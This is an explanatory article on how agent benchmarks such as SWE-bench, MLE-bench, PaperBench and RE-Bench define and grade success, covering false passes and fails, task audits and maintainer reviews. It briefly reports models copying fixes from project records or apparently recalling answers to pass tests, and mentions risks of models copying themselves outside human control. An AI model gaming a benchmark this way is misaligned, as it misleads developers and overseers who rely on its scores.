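# How autonomy benchmarks for AI agents define success

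## What does it mean for an AI agent to succeed at a benchmark task?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for agents differ from older tests of AI models mainly in what counts as an answer. Marking a multiple-choice exam only requires comparing each answer with a key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent has to complete a whole task, and that its output is code, edited files or free text. Somebody then has to devise a way to check that output.

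A success criterion is the rule that determines whether, or how far, an attempt at a task has succeeded. Benchmark designers choose very different criteria. One benchmark requires a repaired program to pass a set of tests, while another requires the agent's result to compare well with those of human competitors. Both kinds of success are reported as percentages, and developers often publish such percentages side by side when they release a model.

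A score also depends on the agent's scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

### Why developers measure autonomy

Benchmark scores matter to customers who want the model that writes the best code, and also to developers deciding what safety precautions a model needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that sufficiently capable systems could carry out dangerous projects on their own, such as developing weapons or copying themselves outside human control. Many leading developers have therefore committed to measuring specific capabilities and using the results to decide which precautions to take.

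Those commitments appear in the companies' safety policies. METR, the research organisation behind the paper by Kwa and colleagues, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of them describe capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and developers compare their evaluation results with these thresholds. Automated AI research is among the most common concerns, because a model that did research at the level of a human expert could speed up the development of further models. Six of the twelve policies list it or a related capability, such as AI self-improvement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

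OpenAI researchers built two well-known benchmarks with AI developers' safety frameworks in mind. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) both present their benchmarks as measures of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research ability for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. SWE-bench took on this role later. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a realistic test of software engineering. By 2026, OpenAI considered tracking such skills an important part of its Preparedness Framework, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

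### Four benchmarks

In a SWE-bench task, the agent receives a codebase and a bug report or feature request from GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. It has to change the code to resolve the report or request. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. On PaperBench, the agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original code. RE-Bench, from METR, contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to occupy a human expert for about eight hours. In one, the agent receives a script that trains a language model and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

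The table shows how each benchmark defines success. The grader is whatever applies the success criterion, whether test code, a scoring script, a language model or a person.

| Benchmark | Task | Grader | Point of comparison | Credit per task | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Resolve a bug report or feature request in an existing codebase | Test code | Tests associated with the project's own fix | All or nothing: every test must pass | Percentage of tasks resolved |
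| MLE-bench | Build a predictive model for a past Kaggle competition | Scoring script, followed by medal cutoffs | Human teams on the competition's leaderboard | All or nothing: a medal or no medal | Percentage of attempts that earn any medal |
| PaperBench | Reproduce the experiments of a research paper | Language model | Rubric written with one of the paper's authors | Partial: weighted share of requirements met | Average replication score over 20 papers |
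| RE-Bench | Improve on a starting solution to a research problem | Scoring script | Starting solution and reference solution | Partial: distance covered between the two solutions | Average normalised score over the tasks |

### From a finished attempt to a headline number

There is no settled standard for what goes into these columns. The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 request for comments on draft guidance. Designers have to decide for themselves what to inspect, who or what grades it, what to compare it with, whether to apply a threshold, and how to combine the results.

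An agent's attempt at a task produces a transcript, the full record of what the agent did, and an outcome, the state in which it left its surroundings. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. SWE-bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench all grade outcomes. For SWE-bench, a program applies the agent's change to the codebase and runs the tests. MLE-bench (Chan et al.) grades a file of predictions, which the agent can produce by any method within the rules. To check that the agent followed the rules, a language model searches the transcript for signs that it wrote the predictions by hand instead of training a model to make them. PaperBench (Starace et al.) reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed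 in. RE-Bench's scoring scripts measure quantities such as a program's running time or a trained model's error.

The choice of grader is largely a trade-off between judgement and savings in time and money. Test code and scoring scripts are fast, cheap and repeatable, but Anthropic calls them brittle because they can mark down a valid solution that doesn't match the expected pattern. People handle unusual solutions better but take far longer. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade attempts at a single paper, so they used a language model instead and checked its verdicts against human ones. This method, called LLM-as-a-judge, can handle open-ended work, but it may give the same submission different verdicts on different runs.

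Automatic grading also affects which tasks enter a benchmark. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automation can lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy to score automatically instead of those they set out to measure. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own task collection, which includes RE-Bench. Because code has to compute the score, solutions must take a prescribed form, and the tasks leave less room for value judgements than real work does.

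Grading also requires a standard to compare the outcome with. SWE-bench and PaperBench use fixed standards, which don't depend on how anyone else performs. The tests for a SWE-bench task come with a change that the project's maintainers accepted when the original problem was solved. A PaperBench rubric, a structured list of requirements, takes several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's authors. MLE-bench uses a relative standard, awarding medals based on where the agent's result would have placed among the human teams that entered the competition. The same accuracy could therefore earn a medal in one competition but not in another with stronger teams. Chan and colleagues saved copies of the leaderboards in 2024, so later agents compete against the same teams. RE-Bench uses two fixed reference points for each task, the solution the agent starts from and a reference solution that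 people wrote for the same problem. The gap between them may be much harder to close on some tasks than on others.

Then comes the question of how much credit an incomplete or middling attempt deserves. Under binary scoring each attempt counts as 1 or 0, with nothing in between. Under partial credit it can earn a score between nothing and full marks. A threshold is the score at which an attempt starts to count as a success, and to binarise a graded score is to turn it into pass or fail by applying one. (The capability thresholds in safety policies are a different thing, and mostly take the form of descriptions in words.)

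SWE-bench scoring is binary. A change that repairs the bug but breaks one unrelated function scores 0, the same as no change at all. On MLE-bench, each attempt first receives a raw score in the competition's own unit, and the medal cutoff then determines whether it counts as a success. Applying the cutoff discards information, but it produces medals that can be counted across competitions with different measures of accuracy and error. Chan and colleagues also publish the raw scores, which they note are hard to aggregate.

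RE-Bench has the same difficulty with seconds and error rates, so its designers normalised the scores. The starting solution scores 0, the reference solution scores 1, and a result between them earns a fraction. PaperBench gives partial credit differently. The judge decides whether a submission meets each of many small requirements, and the replication score is the weighted share that it meets. Starace and colleagues gave credit for correct code and successful runs, as well as for final results that match the paper's, so that scores would rise step by step as agents improved.

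Researchers who use a benchmark can change how its results are scored. Kwa and colleagues needed pass/fail results for their own calculation, so they converted RE-Bench scores to passes and failures, setting the threshold for each task at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. The same attempt can therefore appear as a fraction in one publication and as a failure in another. The threshold also added a comparison with human results that is not part of the normalised score.

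Evaluators who combine results into one score must decide how much weight each result gets. PaperBench's headline number is an average over papers whose rubrics range from 94 entries to 2,551, so a single requirement in a short rubric can move the final figure far more than one in a long rubric. MLE-bench also gives every competition equal weight, although Chan and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15 others. Evaluators must also decide how to score repeated attempts, since agents do not behave the same way twice. They may average over the attempts or give credit if at least one succeeds, a measure known as pass@k.

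### False passes and false fails

A grader that has to answer yes or no can be wrong in two ways. A false pass occurs when it accepts bad work, and a false fail when it rejects good work. (Much of the literature calls them false positives and false negatives.)

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a false pass. Suppose the task is to write a fast version of a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the grader tries only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. Anthropic illustrates a false fail with an audit of Terminal-Bench, another benchmark for agents. A task might ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. An agent that writes a good script but saves it elsewhere fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces false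 passes to tests that check too little of the requested work, and false fails to tests that require details nobody asked for.

Both terms assume an idea of good work that doesn't depend on the grader, and people can disagree about that idea. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy when given a flight-booking problem. The attempt failed the evaluation as written, but Anthropic thought it served the customer better than the expected answer. On that view the verdict was a false fail, though the airline might well have called it correct.

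A score can mislead even when the grader is right about the outcome. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity holds when a positive grade means that the agent completed the task. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Some tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench lacked task validity. They contained deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, and an agent that did nothing received credit for them. Better checking of the final state would not have helped, because leaving the ticket unchanged was the correct result.

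False passes make an agent look more capable than it is, while false fails can hide an ability that a developer's safety policy is meant to catch. These errors may not cancel out, because a benchmark's tests may be mostly too strict or mostly too lax.

Partial credit changes how grading errors affect a score. The PaperBench judge makes thousands of separate pass-or-fail judgments across the 20 papers. Any of them can be wrong, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the weighted average. On RE-Bench, the script that times a program doesn't pass or fail it, so a faulty measurement makes the score too high or too low. This leads to a false pass or a false fail only if someone later applies a threshold and the error moves the score across it.

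## What does passing the hidden tests on SWE-bench show?

The tasks and tests in SWE-bench come from the history of real software projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request, which GitHub calls an issue. A programmer proposed a code change to resolve the issue in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merged it into the official code. Many pull requests also contain tests, short pieces of code that run the program and check the result. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, and included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

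### How the grading works

The agent works on the codebase as it stood just before the pull request, and it can't see the original fix or the tests that came with it. It submits its change as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Grading then takes four steps:

1. A script applies the patch to the old codebase.
2. The script runs the fail-to-pass tests. These failed on the old code and passed once the original fix was in place, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Every task has at least one, and 40% have two or more.
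3. The script runs the regression tests, which passed both before and after the original fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 of them.
4. The script counts the task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

One task from the mathematics library SymPy shows the method at its best. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test gives kernS the same expression and checks that it returns the right expression. A programmer could repair the function in several ways, and all of them would pass.

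The script never compares the agent's code with the original code, which matters because good fixes often differ from one another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct. The text of 45 of them differed from the developers' own patches, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program.

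Passing the hidden tests shows that the program now behaves as expected in the cases the original programmers thought to check, and that it still does what some older tests cover. Researchers in automated program repair, a field older than today's language models, call a patch that passes the tests "plausible". They call it "correct" only if it does what the software is meant to do in every situation it might meet. Tests only sample those situations. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can even run a faulty line of code without checking its result.

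The grading doesn't measure whether the code is readable, fast or documented, or whether it follows the project's conventions. In the original paper, Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests doesn't guarantee reliable work, because they found that models often wrote less thorough, efficient or readable code than people did. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the grading script runs regression tests only from the test files that the original programmers changed along with their fix. An agent can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

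The tasks are mostly small. Brand and Denain looked at SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version that most developers have reported scores on. The people who screened its tasks estimated that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. So a high score is evidence that an agent can make short, well-described repairs to well-known Python code, and much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work out what a vague request means.

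### Correct work that fails

Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check their own fix, and they have no reason to allow for fixes that nobody has proposed. Jimenez and colleagues used those tests to grade other solutions, so details of the original fix became requirements for passing.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The project's programmers decided to phase the setting out. The test therefore checks for a warning, whose wording must match a message the programmers agreed on in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees. An agent that made the setting work would fail the test, even though that is a sensible answer to the issue.

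To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task on how clear the issue was and how fair the tests were, and OpenAI excluded the task if any of them reported a serious problem. They flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and drew SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had mainly removed impossible ones.

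The screening missed many faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these 138 tasks had faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

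The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had what OpenAI called narrow tests, which require the solution to be written in one particular way. In a task from the code checker pylint, a user complains that a tool for drawing diagrams of a program ignores Python's type hints, which label the kind of data a function expects. The tests import a helper function from the original fix, get_annotation, that the user's report never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails because the import fails before the tests check any diagrams.

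Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for work that the description leaves out. The example is SymPy's nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The issue text describes only one problem, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The pull request behind the task fixed that problem and two others, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

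The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because it expected trouble there. Of the 82 faulty tasks it found, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide ones and 7 had other faults. Those 82 are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

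Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

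Some of the difference from OpenAI's 16.4% comes from pool size, since OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks and Brand and Denain reviewed 85. But OpenAI also found faults in a larger share of its pool, 59% compared with 35%. This is surprising, because tasks that all five top submissions failed should be more suspect than tasks that one model solved inconsistently, and Brand and Denain say they judged harshly to get an upper bound. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had six or more engineers review each task, which made it more likely that one of them would think of a correct solution that the tests would reject.

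A more recent estimate is higher still. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models the issue text and tests for every Verified task and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. In one of these, a date-picking widget in Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The issue is a request to stop the crash. The test requires the widget to return the exact text "0-0-0", so it rejects a fix that returns what the user typed, as the widget already does for other invalid dates.

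A language model's classification of a test as too strict is weak evidence by itself, so Aggarwal and Hu checked it in two ways. First, they ran their pair of models on tasks that people had already classified. The models flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the other tasks. Second, they had one of the models loosen the tests on flagged tasks, requiring that the new tests still reject the unrepaired program and accept the original fix. They then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 leaderboard submissions, all of which had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of these patches passed the loosened tests.

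Some of that 61% must be incorrect patches that passed only because the tests were weaker. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed, and most of the ones they inspected were incomplete. They treat their result as an upper limit. On that reading, overly strict tests lowered the score of each of the top 30 submissions by at most 33 to 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

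### How agents pass tasks that auditors call broken

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same design but longer tasks in several programming languages. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to each codebase investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, which produced a count of 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. In summary, OpenAI says about 30% of the tasks are broken.

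Yet the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 70%. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. To reach that, even an agent that solved every sound task would have to pass at least 56 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers counted as broken.

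A "broken" task can be either harder or easier to pass than it should be. Overly strict tests, vague descriptions and misleading descriptions make a task harder. Low-coverage tests, OpenAI's fourth category, make it easier because incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem it found was that tests were too lenient. In one task, users of a discussion forum should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. The audit also found a task whose tests reject a correct solution. The original programmers of a tool called flipt had mistakenly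 made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark's tests date from before the correction, so an agent that implements the operator properly fails them.

Lenient tests can't account for all the surprising passes, though. About 69 tasks have lenient tests by the engineers' count and 30 by the agents', but a score of 80.3% requires 105 surprising passes by the first count and 56 by the second. Agents must also be passing tasks whose tests are too strict or whose descriptions are misleading.

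An agent can pass a test that checks for an unstated requirement by making the same choice as the original programmer. Such a requirement is often conventional, and an agent that reads the surrounding code may choose the expected name or message. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that human annotators had approved but whose tests, on a close reading, require an arbitrary detail such as the exact text of an error message. Nearly all the top submissions pass them. The top 30 submissions still succeed 31% of the time on the Verified tasks that the two models flagged, compared with 88% on the others.

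A model can also pass the hidden tests because it has seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI suspects this of GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had thought almost impossible. It also reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after catching models copying fixes from the projects' records.

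A correct solution can therefore still pass a strict test, but passing depends partly on whether the agent can guess, infer or remember what somebody else did. In some cases that is a real ability, since fitting in with a project's habits is part of a programmer's job. The issue text describes a different ability, though, and a rise in the score may come from either one.

### Wrong work that passes

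False passes are harder to notice because researchers rarely investigate a success. They have to write better tests or have someone read the code to find them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write more thorough tests. The model first wrote tests for parts of the changed code that the original tests never reached. It then wrote plausible patches that passed all the existing tests but contained a subtle mistake, and added tests to catch each one. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

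One example concerns how Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. The task is to pass the user's password through an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another. Environment variables must be text, so the original fix first converts the password to text in case someone has configured it as a number. The only relevant test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches passed without including the conversion.

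*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another Django task, where the fix changes `escape`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, depends on the output of `escape` and has to change with it. The tests check only `escape`, so a patch that fixes it but leaves the second function unchanged passes them all.

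Earlier researchers found fewer false passes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two such results. In one study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. In another, 12.75% of the patches examined from an early GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed. These percentages come from different agents and different sets of patches, so they don't show a trend. The results also depend heavily on the method used. Yu and colleagues note that a previous attempt to add tests automatically had strengthened only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks, while theirs strengthened about half.

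Wu and colleagues caution that additional tests can reject valid alternatives as well as expose mistakes. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues included a step that loosens any new test that rejects a patch equivalent to the original. It can still be hard to tell whether a new test is fair. In the database example, the issue doesn't say that a password might be a number. Someone could reasonably hold that a competent programmer would allow for it, and someone else could call the new test exactly the kind of unstated requirement that OpenAI complains about. The rates of false passes and false fails both depend on how much a programmer should infer from a short bug report, which no test can settle.

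The two kinds of error are similar in size on SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests from Yu and colleagues lower the top 30 scores by 14.56 percentage points on average, and the looser ones from Aggarwal and Hu raise them by up to 12. A headline score might therefore be roughly right even if it counts the wrong tasks as solved. The rankings are less reliable than the general level of the scores. All 30 agents change places with the stricter tests, and 28 of 30 do with the looser ones. A lead of two or three points between top agents is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

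### Would the maintainers merge it?

Researchers can also look for false passes by asking the people who run the projects. In March 2026 METR reported on a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

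METR tried to make the reviews resemble ordinary ones. The maintainers worked in GitHub, on private copies of their projects restored to the right date, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a given patch. METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader, because they couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

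Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR needed to know how often they would turn down work that was good enough. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR reported 50%.

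After this adjustment, the models' average score from the maintainers was 24.2 percentage points lower than their score from the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

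The choice of gap depends on why maintainers rejected a third of the human patches. The adjustment makes sense if those rejections were mostly noise that would affect good AI patches equally often. Maintainers rated the human patches, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which lends this some support because it suggests that many of the rejections were over small matters. METR also tried counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. Under this more lenient criterion, the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

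METR sorted maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests into three main kinds. Some patches didn't fix the problem in the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. In both cases the tests had accepted faulty behaviour. Other patches worked, but the maintainer objected to the quality of the code, which SWE-bench wasn't designed to measure, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

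The choice of grader greatly affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the exact figures unstable because SWE-bench has few long tasks, but it considers the large difference between them robust. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time.

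METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. The study covers three projects and one agent scaffold, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR claims only that a SWE-bench score doesn't show how often the models produced work that maintainers would accept, not that they were incapable of it.

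METR had looked more closely at what was wrong with such patches in an earlier pilot, reported in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. These were bigger jobs than most SWE-bench tasks, with original solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and decided that none could be merged as it stood.

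| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The right-hand column covers only four patches, so each accounts for 25 points and only the broad pattern is meaningful. Passing the tests was associated with working core functionality and had no clear connection to anything else. One of the four patches added a function that cuts text without splitting emoji in half. It did exactly what the human version did, but it lacked adequate tests or documentation and repeated work that an existing function could have done. METR's staff thought someone could fix it in 15 minutes. They estimated an average of 26 minutes for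 the four patches, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for a typical issue. By that measure, a patch that passed the tests was still quite useful, even though it counted as a failure under METR's all-or-nothing rule.

The pilot applied a higher standard than the later study, since it counted missing tests against the agent. The reviewers were also METR staff, who were less qualified than the maintainers to judge what the projects would accept. Both projects are old and have strict standards, and a small company might use code that their maintainers would send back.

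These models are all at least a year old, and METR says that newer ones might do better. Some developers have started to build the maintainers' standard into their benchmarks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches against criteria for whether a project could merge them, using a method Cognition developed with open-source maintainers. A patch that misses an essential criterion scores 0, and any other patch earns a weighted share of the marks. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent and designed the tasks to be hard, so these scores don't show how today's models would fare with METR's maintainers on SWE-bench. They do suggest that models can't yet reliably write mergeable code.

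### Why METR found one false fail and OpenAI found many

METR's main calculation assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR showed its maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue, or 3.7% of the issues. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR also studied.

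The main reason is how they chose their tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. Faulty tests are more common among these, because a capable agent eventually solves the fair tasks and keeps failing the unfair ones. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 5% of the tasks that at least nine in ten top submissions solve, and 85% of the tasks that none of them solve. METR's 31 patches came up during a pilot and a later check. METR didn't pick them at random, but it didn't pick them for being suspicious either. Some models in its study also failed many fair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, passed the tests on only about a third of the issues, and most failures by a model at that level are probably genuine.

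The two organisations also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers considered whether the tests would reject some correct solution, whether or not any agent had written it. METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge particular patches that had failed the tests. A maintainer could still reject a working patch for its style, even if the test it failed was unfair. Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so if unfair tests had rejected five working patches in METR's sample, one would expect maintainers to accept about two of them.

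METR's sample was also small. Even if METR had drawn its 27 issues at random, finding one false fail would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 19%. The choice of projects probably matters less. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged between 20% and 31% of the tasks in each of the seven projects that contribute the most tasks, so unfair tests don't seem to be confined to a few projects.

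METR repeated its calculation with a false-fail rate of 3.7% and found about the same gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. A higher rate would narrow the gap, because some of the work METR counted as rejected would have been acceptable. It would not change the outcome for patches that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected after reading them.

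## What does a Kaggle medal on MLE-bench show?

To earn a medal on MLE-bench, an agent has to make predictions that rank high enough among the human teams in a past Kaggle competition. The result therefore depends on how well those teams did, unlike a pass on SWE-bench.

### From a file of predictions to a medal

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed competitions. They left out Kaggle's "Community" competitions, which are checked less for quality, and screened the remaining 586 by hand to choose their 75. They wanted clear descriptions, problems typical of current machine-learning work, and scores they could compute on their own machines. The tasks range from recognising dog breeds in photographs to finding traces of ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

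In the Aerial Cactus competition, for example, the task is to decide whether an aerial photograph shows a cactus. The agent receives the competition's description, one set of photographs with the answers and another set without them. It has up to 24 hours to train a model on the first set, apply it to the second and save the predictions in a file. A script on the evaluator's computer compares the file with the hidden answers, calculates the raw score and finds where that score would have ranked on the saved leaderboard.

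Kaggle competitions may have two leaderboards, a public one that shows scores while the competition is running and a private one that decides the final ranking. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard because competitors sometimes fit their models too closely to the public one. Agents also get less feedback than human competitors did. Kaggle often lets a team make up to five scored submissions a day, whereas MLE-bench's checking tool reports only whether a file is valid.

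### How the bar moves

MLE-bench copies Kaggle's rules for medals, which depend on the number of teams.

| Teams in the competition | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Best 10% | Best 20% | Best 40% |
| 100 to 249 | First 10 places | Best 20% | Best 40% |
| 250 to 999 | First 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams | First 50 places | First 100 places |
| 1,000 or more | First 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams | Best 5% | Best 10% |

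In a competition with 200 teams, 80th place earns bronze, so 40% of the field gets a medal. With 1,000 teams, 100th place earns the last bronze, so 10% get a medal. The share that gets gold varies even more. With 100 teams, the first 10 get gold, or 10% of the field, but with 5,000 teams only the first 20 do, or 0.4%.

The sliding scale should make a medal represent a similar level of achievement in competitions of any size. This is plausible if big competitions attract many casual entrants, because finishing 100th out of 1,000 is then not much harder than finishing 80th out of 200. But the scale doesn't account for how difficult the problem is or how close the top scores are.

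*MLZero* (Fang, Han et al., 2025) lists the raw scores that earn medals in the benchmark's easier competitions. In Aerial Cactus, the cutoffs for bronze, silver and gold are all 1.0000, and the median team scored 0.9991. An agent that scored 0.9995 would therefore beat the median but win no medal. In Random Acts of Pizza, where the task is to predict whether an online request for a free pizza will succeed, a score of 0.70 wins bronze.

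Both competitions use the same metric. If you pick one positive and one negative example at random, the score is the chance that the model rates the positive one higher, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The cactus model misranks about one pair in 2,000 and gets no medal, while the pizza model misranks three in ten and gets bronze. Both results are correct, because many teams could recognise a cactus perfectly and few could predict generosity at all.

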